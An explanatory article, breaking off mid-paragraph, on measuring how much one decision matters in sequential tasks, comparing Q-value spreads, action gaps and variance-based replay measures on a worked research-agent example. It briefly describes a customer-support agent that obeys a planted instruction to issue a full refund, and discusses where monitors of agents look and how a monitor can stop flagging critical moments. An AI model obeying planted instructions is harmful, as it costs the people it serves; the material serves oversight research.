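# Measuring how much a single decision matters in a sequential task

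## What it means for one decision to matter

In a sequential task, an agent makes decisions one after another, and each decision can change the situation it faces next. Examples include playing chess, driving across a city, and a research assignment in which a language model makes forty calls to search engines and other software before it writes an answer. The result often arrives only at the end, as a success or a failure, and depends on the whole series of decisions. A measure of importance quantifies how much that result depends on a single decision.

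Some decisions matter much more than others. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the video game Pong, where a player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. While the ball is far away, a move in the wrong direction does no harm because there is time to correct it. When the ball is close, the same move can lose the point. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, think that in many tasks a robot's choice of action makes little difference in most situations and matters a lot in a few. A car on an empty highway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence, but a car has to slow down at once if the vehicle directly ahead brakes hard. A task need not follow this pattern, because a failure can also result from a hundred small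 errors, with no single decision that stands out.

Marvin Minsky raised this question in 1961 as the credit assignment problem, or how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that came before it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) found that researchers still broadly agree on the intuition but differ on the mathematics. It compares about ten different formulas for the influence of an action.

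### What people want the measures for

One use of measuring how much a decision matters is to direct human attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined calls to software tools by agents running on the company's Claude models. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly, the company suggests, because approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which decisions matter. Some evidence suggests that the benefit could be large. When Grushin and colleagues ranked moments in the Atari game Beamrider by how few mistakes one trained agent could safely make, the 5% with the least room for error contained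 47% of the agent's losses.

Engineers also want to find which step caused a failure. A failed run may have thousands of steps, and the cause isn't always the obvious one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the request, issues the refund and sends the customer a message. The refund step only carries out the decision made one step earlier, so an engineer needs to fix that decision rather than the refund step.

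Estimates of a decision's importance can also help people decide whether to deploy a system at all. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who learns that a self-driving car treats stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical, and who reasonably declines to ride in it. The estimates can also help determine whether a deployment is low-stakes, meaning that a small number of decisions cannot do much damage. Developers use them in training as well, to concentrate the learning signal on the steps that produced the result.

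### The task in symbols

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. Pignatelli and colleagues set out the definitions in full. Leaving aside some refinements, they come to this:

- The *state* is the situation in which the agent makes a decision, including everything that bears on what can happen next. Write s for a state, and sₜ for the state at step t.
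- The *action* is what the agent does there: aₜ, one of the options available in sₜ.
- The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses, usually random to some degree: π(a | s) = the probability of choosing action a in state s.
- The *outcome*, or return, is the score of the finished run: R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, the sum of the rewards along the way. In many tasks R is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.
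- The *Q-value* is the average outcome if the agent takes action a in state s and a given policy makes every decision after that: Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a], where E stands for the average over all the ways the run could go.
- The *value* of a state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action: V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a).
- The *advantage* is how much better an action is than that average: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

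The policy that chooses actions after the decision is the *continuation policy*. Every Q-value depends on it, which is easy to forget because the short notation leaves it out. If the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a Q-value is the probability of success.

Language-model agents fit this scheme fairly well. In Shah's version, the state is the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. The action is what the model does next, such as calling a tool, and the user supplies a function that scores the finished run between 0 and 1. The recorded sequence of states, actions and tool results is a *trajectory*, or run. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats the model's complete response in one turn as a single action and says runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns. Zhang also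 notes that the fit is imperfect because part of the state lies outside the conversation, for instance on a web page or in a server's files, so two agents with identical transcripts may be in different states.

None of these quantities measures importance on its own, and a high value doesn't show that an action matters. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which the first action alone determines the reward. After a good first move, every later action leads to the full reward, so all of them are optimal but none of them matters.

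### A research agent with three decisions

An invented task, small enough to work out by hand, lets us compare measures on the same numbers. A research agent has to answer a question. It picks a source, chooses how to word a note about what it found, and then either checks its answer or submits it unchecked. The run scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Decision | Action | Probability that the agent chooses it | Probability of success afterwards |
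|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick a source | Right source | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| | Wrong source | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2. Word a note | Any wording | any | unchanged |
| 3. Finish, after the right source | Check the answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | Don't check | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Delete the work | about 0.001 | 0 |

The 0.8 in the top row follows from the figures for Decision 3. Once the agent has the right source, it checks half the time and skips the check half the time, so the value of that state is

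0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8.

The wording of the note changes nothing, so the value is still 0.8 after Decision 2. At the very start, before the agent has picked a source, the value is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

So roughly three runs in four succeed. Deleting the work is a disaster, but the agent does it about once in 1,000 times, and including it would lower the 0.8 only to about 0.799. It is safe to ignore when calculating averages, but may not be for other purposes.

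### Five choices behind every measure

Everything about the research agent is now on the table, and there is still no single answer to the question of which decision matters most. Zhang writes the general form of a comparison as

Δ = E[R(run with a) − R(run with a′)],

where a is the action under study, a′ is an alternative drawn from some declared set, and both runs start from the same state and continue under the same rules. A different source of alternatives gives a different quantity, and so does a different continuation policy or scoring rule. Zhang therefore objects to calling all of them "credit", and proposes that researchers fill in a card stating what they compared with what. It is a slightly bureaucratic remedy for a real problem: two people can measure "importance" correctly and get different answers because they measured different things.

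Measures of how much a decision matters differ most visibly in the alternatives they compare. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) discusses a rule by which a teacher program decides when its student needs advice. The rule compares the best available action with the worst, which amounts to assuming that the student will choose the worst. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with acting at random. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, also give every available action equal weight, while Shah draws the alternative from the agent's own policy. The research agent's option of deleting the work shows how much this choice affects the result. Deletion alone sets the lower end of a best-against-worst comparison, but it counts for a third with equal weights and a thousandth under the agent's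 own policy.

The agent's own policy is the natural reference if the concern is what is likely to go wrong, and the worst action is the natural reference if the concern is what could go wrong, for example if an attacker gains influence over the agent. Weighting all actions equally makes sense for a joystick with a handful of positions, but much less sense for a language model, whose possible actions include every string of text it could produce, most of it gibberish. Using the worst action also has a practical problem because, as Grushin and colleagues point out, the action an agent ranks lowest may not actually be bad, in which case the comparison understates how much is at stake.

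How much a decision matters also depends on which policy acts after it. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, assume optimal play from then on. Grushin and colleagues considered this assumption but rejected it. It would make importance depend on the task alone and not on one agent's quirks, but it requires finding an optimal policy, which can be intractable. Like Karino and colleagues, they let the agent's own policy resume. For the research agent, choosing the right source has a Q-value of 0.8 only because this agent skips the check half the time. If a policy that always checks took over, the Q-value would be 0.9.

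An ideal continuation can make a decision look less or more important than it is for the real agent. A mistake may look harmless because the ideal continuation repairs it when the real agent would not. A decision may also look more important because the ideal continuation uses an opportunity that the real agent would miss. Pignatelli and colleagues note, for example, that picking up a key means little if the policy never goes on to open the door. For supervising a particular agent, that agent's own policy seems the better choice because it will determine the actions that follow.

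A measure that specifies which policy acts after the decision must also specify when that policy takes over. Grushin and colleagues replace the agent's actions with random ones for up to 32 consecutive steps before its policy resumes. For one of their Pong agents, short runs of random actions had little effect even at moments that looked critical.

How much a decision matters depends on the outcome chosen, even when the task comes with a score. The wording of the note is irrelevant only because the score covers just the final answer. If a colleague had to reuse the notes, and the score reflected that, Decision 2 might matter a good deal. The same score gives 0 to both a wrong answer and deleted work, though most people would much rather have the wrong answer. The outcome also depends on how much later rewards count. Grushin and colleagues discount them by 1% per step, which lets them stop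 counting after 459 steps, when a reward is worth about a hundredth of an immediate one. They acknowledge that undiscounted points may mean more to users in some applications, but they consider it fairer to judge an agent by the discounted total it learned to maximize. If a language model assigns the score, Shah warns, its errors add noise to every comparison.

A measure can also rate either the state or the action taken in it. Spielberg and Azaria use the example of a driving teacher who tells a student to watch out for an obstacle without saying whether to brake or steer. The teacher is warning that the situation calls for a choice that will matter. The advantage, by contrast, rates a particular action. A driver who brakes in good time was in an important state and did nothing wrong, so a list of important states can include ones where the agent acted well. An engineer assigning blame therefore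 needs a rating of the action, but an overseer who has to decide where to look before the agent acts can only use a rating of the state.

That difference is close to the difference between asking how much a decision matters before it is made and asking once the result is known. Beforehand, importance is an average over possible futures, while afterwards there is only one recorded run to judge. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which studies failures in teams of language-model agents, takes the second approach. It defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, and if there are several, it picks the earliest.

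Suppose the research agent picks the right source, skips the check and gets the answer wrong. This happens in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 13.5% of runs, which is about half of all its failures. Before the run, the agent might have picked the wrong source. We now know it didn't, which leaves the missing check as the suspected cause. But the success rates with and without a check, 0.9 and 0.7, are averages over many runs, so they don't settle whether a check would have prevented this particular failure.

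## The gap between the best and the worst available action

While the outcome of a run is still open, the most direct way to measure how much a decision matters is to compare the Q-values of the available actions. If they are all equal, it makes no difference which action the agent picks. The most common formula takes the two extremes:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The gap between the best and the worst available action is the *Q-value spread* of the state. When runs score 1 or 0, it is the difference in the probability of success between the two actions. For the research agent, the spread is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when it picks a source, 0 when it words the note, and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 when it decides whether to check its answer. By this measure, picking the source is three times as important as checking, which seems reasonable. However, the spread depends on which actions count as available.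 If deleting the work counts, the spread at the last decision rises to 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and that decision becomes the most important of the three, even though the agent behaves as it did before.

### Four versions of the gap

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the spread to decide when a trained program should advise a beginner. They credit the formula to Clouse's *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), a doctoral thesis about programs that ask a teacher for help when their confidence is low. Clouse used the spread to approximate the learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor instead calculated it from the fully trained teacher's Q-values, which makes it a better measure of how much the state matters but less informative about the student.

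Huang and colleagues replaced the worst action with the average, giving every action equal weight. They call a state critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold that the user sets. With two actions, this difference is exactly half the spread.

The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. It comes from the separate question of why learning programs often play almost perfectly while their Q-values are still far off. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) considers states with only two actions. If the error in each estimated Q-value is less than half the gap, the program still chooses the better action. If the gap is tiny, the program may choose the wrong action but loses little by it. In a test problem with 500 states, the error in the Q-values shrank roughly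 as 0.95ᵏ after k rounds of calculation, while the loss in performance shrank roughly as 0.95 to the power 1.85k. At those rates, 40 rounds cut the error by a factor of 8 and the loss by a factor of 44. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses the term for any number of actions.

"Criticality" is a looser idea. Spielberg and Azaria first described it as a number between 0 and 1, supplied by a human trainer and proportional to the variance of the optimal Q-values across actions. Their later paper, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), requires only a measure of variability that is 0 when all actions have the same expected return. They left the definition loose because a human trainer often doesn't know the optimal policy. In Pong, for example, the trainer could set criticality to 1 whenever the ball is approaching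 and 0 otherwise, or could raise it as the ball gets closer. This makes it convenient to put human judgment into a training procedure, but it gives two people no way to settle a disagreement about how critical a state is.

The three exact formulas give these results for the research agent. The last column shows how large each measure appears on average when six actions are equally good but the estimates contain random errors, a problem discussed below.

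| Measure | Pick a source | Word a note | Finish | Finish, with deletion | Six equal actions, noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Best minus average | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Best minus second best | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

### Experiments with teachers, summaries and trust

Torrey and Taylor limited how many times each teacher could advise a student. The limit was 1,000 times in a version of Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and 100 times in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One teacher gave all its advice in the first states that the student met. Another gave advice only in states where the spread exceeded a threshold. Each learning curve was an average over at least 30 independent students.

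Saving advice for important states helped a little. Torrey and Taylor describe the advantage in Pac-Man as slight but consistent when teacher and student were of the same kind. The two strategies differed significantly in four of the six teacher-student combinations they report for that game. The comparison slightly favors the spread, because the researchers tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one for each pair, while early advice has no threshold to tune. A bigger improvement in Pac-Man came from having the student announce its move first, so that the teacher could advise only when the state was important and the move was wrong. The spread alone doesn't show whether the student is about to make a mistake.

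Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the same formula to help people judge an agent without watching it for hours. Their program ran 50 simulated games of Pac-Man, calculated the spread at every step and kept five short clips around the states with the largest spreads. The researchers made these summaries for three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. They showed 40 participants summaries of two agents at a time and paid a bonus for picking the better agent.

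The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with these summaries as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were a weak comparison, because the best agent took more risks early on and participants mistook this for bad play. Compared with randomly chosen clips, the odds were 2.4 times as high, and the difference was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds were 3.1 times as high as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high for a variant that avoided showing similar situations twice. Participants chose better with the spread-based summaries than with the random ones, but were no more confident. Amitai and Amir (2022) later found in *I Don't Think So* that such summaries are useful but limited for comparing agents, and proposed showing where the agents disagree.

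Huang and colleagues tested whether critical states help people decide when to take over from a machine. Their first study had 72 participants. Most saw a hand-picked set of critical states for a program that plays Pong, and some of these sets contained deliberate errors. A comparison group learned only that the program wins 95% of the time. Seeing the program make the wrong move in a critical state sharply reduced participants' trust. Leaving out a critical state, or including one that wasn't critical, did not significantly reduce it. Almost half of the participants who saw a set without errors still wanted to take control in critical states where the program would have done fine.

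The second study, with 60 participants, used two driving policies with nearly the same crash rate, one per 700 time steps for the better policy and one per 640 for the worse. The worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one handled. Participants saw ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute recording. Only those who saw critical states chose to take control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. They also reported more trust in the better policy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

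These experiments support the idea that large differences in Q-values point to moments worth looking at. None of them compared one version of the gap with another, so we can't use them to choose a formula. They also took place in games and a driving simulator, where researchers could use a fixed list of actions and read the Q-values from a trained program. Both are harder to do in other settings.

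### The list of actions can decide the answer

An agent that can edit files can often delete its work at any step. If the research agent can do so at all three decisions, the spreads become 0.8 for picking a source, 0.8 for wording the note and 0.9 for finishing. The wording of the note still changes nothing, but it now looks as important as the choice of source. When some available action always scores 0, the spread equals the Q-value of the best action, so it measures how well the run is going rather than how much the decision matters.

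Driving has the same problem. Spielberg and Azaria point out that a car on a straight, empty road seems to be in a non-critical state, although the driver could turn sharply and hit a wall. The gap between the best and worst actions is large there, as it is almost everywhere on the road. The variance across actions can remain low because most actions, such as a modest change of speed, do no harm. For someone worried about sabotage, the large gap is correct, since the driver could crash at almost any moment, but a measure that flags almost every moment doesn't help them decide where to look.

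An average over actions depends on how finely the actions are divided. With checking, not checking and deletion as the three options, the best-minus-average gap at the last decision is 0.9 − 0.53 = 0.37. Listing eight equally good ways to check the answer, instead of one, raises the average to 0.79 and reduces the gap to 0.11, although the agent can do nothing new. Huang and colleagues had to choose how to divide their car's continuous steering, and used 200 evenly spaced actions.

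Disasters do not affect the action gap, so it stays at 0.2 after the deletion. But the action gap can understate how much a decision matters. If a driver can avoid a crash equally well by braking or by changing lanes, the best and second-best actions are tied and the gap is 0, even though doing nothing would cause the crash.

A language model has too many possible actions to list, so an evaluator has to work with a sample. At a rate of one deletion in 1,000 attempts, ten samples from the research agent's policy would include a deletion about 1% of the time, while 1,000 samples would include one about 63% of the time. Including a deletion raises the spread at the last decision from 0.2 to 0.9. Amir and Amir also acknowledge that when there are many possible actions, the worst may be one that the agent would never consider. A spread is therefore hard to interpret without the list of actions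 used to calculate it.

### Whose Q-values, and for how many mistakes

Even with a fixed list of actions, the spread depends on who acts next. If an agent that always checks its answer took over, the Q-value of the right source would be 0.9 instead of 0.8. If the wrong source's Q-value stayed at 0.2, the spread would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The spread at a decision can therefore grow because the agent got better at a later step. In Spielberg and Azaria's basketball example, a position that allows a three-point shot matters less for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional.

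The Q-values also describe only a single departure from the continuation policy. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that faces an endless supply of cake. Eating brings an immediate reward but half the time sends the agent permanently to a bad state, so abstaining is optimal. They choose the numbers so that an agent that eats once and then always abstains loses a small amount ε. An agent that always eats loses ε/(1 − γ/2), where γ is the weight on a reward one step later. This loss is almost 2ε when γ is close to 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises the same objection to the action gap and proposes comparing whole policies that differ at the state in question.

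The gap at one decision doesn't measure the harm from repeating a mistake. This matters for oversight because an agent that makes a mistake once may well make it again in the next similar state. In a simulated bicycle ride that Bellemare and colleagues study, the agent acts every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride typically takes at least 50,000 steps. Each step contributes little to success, so someone who looked only for large gaps might find no important decisions, even though the agent's actions together determine whether it falls.

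### Noise makes unimportant decisions look important

So far the Q-values have been exact. In practice they are estimates, and their errors tend to widen the spread between the highest and the lowest. Suppose six actions are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Chance will probably have raised the highest estimate and lowered the lowest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected measured spread is 2.53 standard errors, or about 0.25, although the true spread is 0.

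The bias grows with the number of actions unless the number of runs per action also grows. For equally good actions, the expected spread is 0.11 with 2 actions, 0.31 with 10, and 0.50 with 100.

A standard error of 0.1 is realistic for an evaluator who estimates Q-values by running the task repeatedly. If an action succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error after n runs is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which equals 0.1 at n = 16. If the evaluator tested six wordings of the research agent's note with 16 runs each, the spread would be about 0.25 on average, even though the wording has no effect on success. With 16 runs for each of its two actions, the decision whether to check would have a spread of about 0.21. The choice of wording would therefore usually rank above the decision whether to check, which changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

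Quadrupling the number of runs only halves the false spread. The evaluator can correct for it without extra runs by using half of the existing ones to choose which actions look best and worst, and the other half to estimate the difference between those two. Chance errors in the first half then no longer inflate the estimate. The estimate instead tends to be too low, because the first half may pick the wrong pair, and no pair can have a larger true difference than the actual best and worst. This method therefore suits someone who wants to avoid false alarms, but not someone who needs an upper limit on the possible damage.

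### Learned Q-values can lose the information

Most of the experiments above avoided repeated runs by reading Q-values from a program that had learned them. Such a program can be good at the task and still have inaccurate Q-values for actions it rarely takes, because it only has to rank the best action first. Measuring the spread also requires an accurate Q-value for the worst action.

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tracked this during training by saving each agent every 100 games and measuring the variance of its Q-values across actions, a measure related to the spread. The agents had to cross a maze through a narrow passage between two cliffs. The researchers compared two schedules for exploration, the random moves an agent makes to learn their effects. With a standard schedule that steadily reduces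 these moves, the passage measured as critical early in training, but its measured criticality then faded, even though the agents continued to perform well. With a schedule that adjusted exploration to performance, the passage remained critical, and the agents' rewards were about the same.

The researchers call this *unlearning* criticality. The agent's estimate of the spread faded even though the gap was no safer, since a move up or down there still ended the game. If anything, the true spread should grow as an agent improves, because the right move becomes more likely to lead to the goal while the wrong move remains just as bad.

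Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulated highway driving. Under the standard schedule, the measured criticality of four hand-made dangerous situations generally declined after about 1,000 games, while driving performance continued to improve. The adaptive schedule preserved the measured criticality in three of the four situations. The researchers suggest that agents need varied experience in critical states, but the reason isn't settled. In the maze, both groups passed through the gap about 6,000 times, and the agents that lost the information had chosen more evenly among the four directions. The experiment used only five agents per schedule in each environment, so it shows that unlearning can happen but not how common it is. The researchers also caution that a high variance may reflect uncertainty about the Q-values rather than a decision that matters.

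*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) studied critics in long language-model tasks. A critic is a learned model that predicts the outcome from a point partway through a run. On two benchmarks, the paper compared a critic's ranking of pairs of actions with estimates from repeated runs. The ranking was less accurate for decisions further from the end of the run, and close to guessing for the furthest ones. A spread based on such a critic would therefore be least reliable early in a run, when the research agent makes its most important choice.

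Huang and colleagues left open whether to trust a policy that performs well but treats the wrong states as critical. They suspected that people shouldn't, because it will probably fail in situations that didn't come up in training. The unlearning result gives a more immediate reason for caution, since a monitor that relies on the agent's own Q-values could stop flagging the gap between the cliffs even though a single wrong move there still ends the run.

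## How much outcomes vary when the decision is made again

A single disastrous option that the agent almost never takes can determine the Q-value spread. An alternative is to let the agent make the same decision many times and measure how much the expected outcome varies with its choice. This accounts for every action and can give common actions more weight than rare ones.

Karino and colleagues derive such a measure from the variance of the outcome. Before the agent acts, the outcome is uncertain partly because the agent could choose different actions, and partly because of everything that can happen afterwards. They define the importance of a state as the reduction in variance that comes from choosing the action:

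I(s) = Var(R | s) − Eₐ[Var(R | s, a)].

The first term is the variance of the outcome in state s, and the second is the average variance that remains after the choice. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the first term in two:

Var(R | s) = Varₐ(E[R | s, a]) + Eₐ[Var(R | s, a)].

The last term cancels, and E[R | s, a] is the Q-value, which leaves

I(s) = Varₐ(Q(s, a)).

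The importance of a state is the variance of its Q-values across actions. An evaluator therefore needs only the average outcome of each action, which is much easier to estimate than the full distribution of outcomes.

Before the research agent picks a source, its probability of success is 0.74, so the variance of the outcome is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. Afterward, the probability is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the source, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both cases. The choice of source therefore accounts for 0.0324 of the variance. The square root of this is a standard deviation of 0.18, which is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the probability of success. The corresponding standard deviation is 0 for wording the note and 0.10 for deciding whether to check.

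The choice of source changes the success rate by 60 percentage points but accounts for only 17% of the variance in the outcome. The decision whether to check, after choosing the right source, accounts for another 5%. The other 78% comes from everything else that can go right or wrong. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies the training of language-model agents, uses the same split to measure the fraction of the variance due to chance events in the agent's environment, which it calls the "luck share". It cautions that the rest of the variance isn't pure skill, since the agent's actions can determine whether it survives a fault.

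### Equal weights or the agent's own

The formula leaves open whether to weight the actions equally, as Karino and colleagues do, or by how often the agent picks them. The results for the research agent can be very different:

| Decision | Q-value spread | Standard deviation, equal weights | Standard deviation, agent's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a source | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Word a note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
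| Finish | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Finish, with deletion | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

If deleting the work counts as an option, the last decision matters most by both the spread and the equally weighted standard deviation. If the standard deviation uses the agent's own weights instead, the choice of source matters most, because one deletion in 1,000 attempts barely affects the variance.

Weighting actions by the agent's own probabilities also keeps the result from depending on how finely the actions are divided. Listing eight equally good ways to check the answer, instead of one, reduces the equally weighted figure from 0.39 to 0.27. The probability-weighted figure stays the same because the eight versions share the probability that the single version had. This matters a great deal for language models, which can word almost any action in many ways.

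The disadvantage is that a decision appears to matter less as the agent gets better at making it. If the agent picks the wrong source with probability p, the standard deviation is 0.6 × √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.18 when p is 0.1, 0.06 when p is 0.01, and 0 when the agent never picks the wrong source, even though picking it would be equally harmful in all three cases. Mahale (*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, 2026) points out that if an agent always takes the same action, redrawing it can't reveal any effect, however decisive the step. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original.

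Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, defend giving a step a score of zero even when it may be logically necessary. They imagine a model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression doesn't change the model's chance of success, because the model would have worked out that part anyway. A score of zero is reasonable for explaining what separates an agent's successes from its failures, but not for assessing the risk from an attacker.

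Karino and colleagues tested the equally weighted version on agents that were still learning. In a cliff maze like that of Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues, the narrow passage had the highest importance. In Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, states were critical when the paddle had to move to reach the ball. A state just before contact was not critical if the paddle would hit the ball whatever the agent did. The researchers also had agents in critical states skip exploration 95% of the time and take the action currently estimated to be best. In the maze, this reduced the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path from 22,815 to 6,450.

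They labeled the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical. This is convenient for training, but it can't show whether a task has any critical states, because some states will always be in the top 10%.

### Estimating the variance by replay

An evaluator who has no learned Q-values, or doesn't trust them, can estimate the variance by replay:

1. Restore the state just before the decision, including any files or web pages that the agent can change.
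2. Draw K actions from the agent's policy.
3. For each action, run the task to the end N times and score each run.
4. Average the N scores for each action to estimate its Q-value.
5. Calculate the variance of the K averages.
6. Subtract the part of that variance that comes from chance in the continuations.

Each action needs several continuations because, as Shah notes, replaying a step also redraws every later step. Two runs can end differently even if they began with the same action. The averages in step 4 therefore vary even when the action makes no difference, and the correction in step 6 is

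corrected variance = variance of the K averages − (average variance among runs with the same action) / N.

The wording of the research agent's note shows why the correction is necessary. Every wording leads to success with probability 0.8, so the variance among runs with the same wording is 0.16. With four continuations per wording, the averages have a variance of 0.16 / 4 = 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Without the correction, the wording would appear to matter more than the choice of source really does, even though it has no effect on success. The uncorrected figures for the three decisions would be about 0.27, 0.20 and 0.22, compared with true values of 0.18, 0 and 0.10.

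*Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016) proves that corrections of this kind give the true variance on average, but an individual estimate can still be far off. With ten wordings and four continuations each, the corrected variance for the note would typically be about 0.02 above or below its true value of zero. The true variance at the decision whether to check is 0.01, so 40 runs aren't enough to reliably tell the two decisions apart. With 32 continuations per wording, or 320 runs, the typical error would fall to about 0.002. Some corrected estimates will also be negative, although a true variance can't be. Rounding these up to zero reintroduces some of the bias.

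If the number of runs is fixed, the evaluator has to choose between sampling more actions and running more continuations per action. More continuations per action reduce the noise, but sampling fewer actions makes it easier to miss a rare one. Ten draws from the research agent's policy miss the wrong source about 35% of the time, and the choice of source then seems not to matter. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) finds that, for the uncorrected estimate, the number of actions and the number of continuations per action typically both have to grow as the number of runs grows.

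Replaying decisions can take many runs and still reveal little. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) had agents find the files relevant to a software problem and scored each agent by the fraction of those files it found. They ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in 38 tasks and estimated how much the expected score changed between points. About 5% of the changes were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

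The steps may still have mattered. If each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 80% succeed, the difference between the averages of two sets of eight runs has a standard error of 0.2, which is as large as the effect of the research agent's check. He et al. likewise describe their result as a limit on what they could measure at a feasible cost.

The final score varied more among continuations from the same point in some tasks than in others. After an adjustment for the average score, the task explained 64% of the differences in this variability, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The position of the step in the run explained almost nothing. However, this variability is the total variance of the outcome, Var(R | s), which can be high even if the next action makes no difference. It shows which tasks are unpredictable, but it can't identify which decisions make them so.

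### Redrawing the decisions of a search agent

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, found large differences between decisions when they resampled the actions of an agent that answers factual questions by searching the web. They wanted to concentrate training on the decisions that matter, so they first measured how many there were. They define the criticality of a state as

C(s) = standard deviation of R(s, a) when a is drawn from π(· | s),

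where R(s, a) is the score of a run that takes action a and then continues with *greedy decoding*. This means that the language model always produces the most likely next piece of text, so its later decisions involve no randomness.

The researchers applied this to 70 questions, which produced 294 states. In over half of the states, redrawing the action had almost no effect on the score. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the score was above 0.4. If scores are 0 or 1, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, and a value above 0.4 means that both results occurred in more than 20% of the draws. States in which the agent was about to search or open a page were more critical than those in which it was about to read or answer, and the first few states generally mattered more than later ones.

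One question in the paper is who is married to the performer of the song "Hold On", Rosanne Cash. One agent found that Cash had married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and answered with his name. Another agent, trained with Shen and colleagues' method, searched once more and found that Cash had since married John Leventhal. They consider the critical state to be the point where one agent answered and the other kept searching.

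The study supports the idea that a few decisions have most of the influence, but its tasks were short, with about four states per question. About 29 of the 294 states (10%) were highly critical, which is fewer than one for every two questions. We can't tell from this whether a run of 100 steps would contain ten critical decisions, one, or none.

With greedy decoding, one continuation per action is enough if the search tool always returns the same results, but luck can still affect the measure. Suppose 80% of the possible wordings of the research agent's note happen to lead to a right answer under greedy decoding. The standard deviation is then 0.4, even if every wording would have the same 80% success rate with normal sampling. Small changes in wording with unpredictable later effects could explain some of the states above 0.4. The many states close to zero suggest that this doesn't happen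 everywhere.

Because resampling takes a lot of compute, Shen and colleagues also checked whether critical states had higher *action entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over actions. Critical states did have higher entropy (p = 0.002), with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that a randomly chosen high-criticality state had higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one about 71% of the time.

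Some association is expected, because an agent that always takes the same action has zero entropy and, with these weights, zero criticality. The comparison therefore can't show whether entropy also identifies decisions that an agent confidently gets wrong. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their training method works less well for such decisions.

### Resampling the sentences of a model's reasoning

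Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If each sentence counts as an action, resampling can show which sentences affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences. They then restarted the model 100 times from each sentence, or about 14,000 runs for an average chain.

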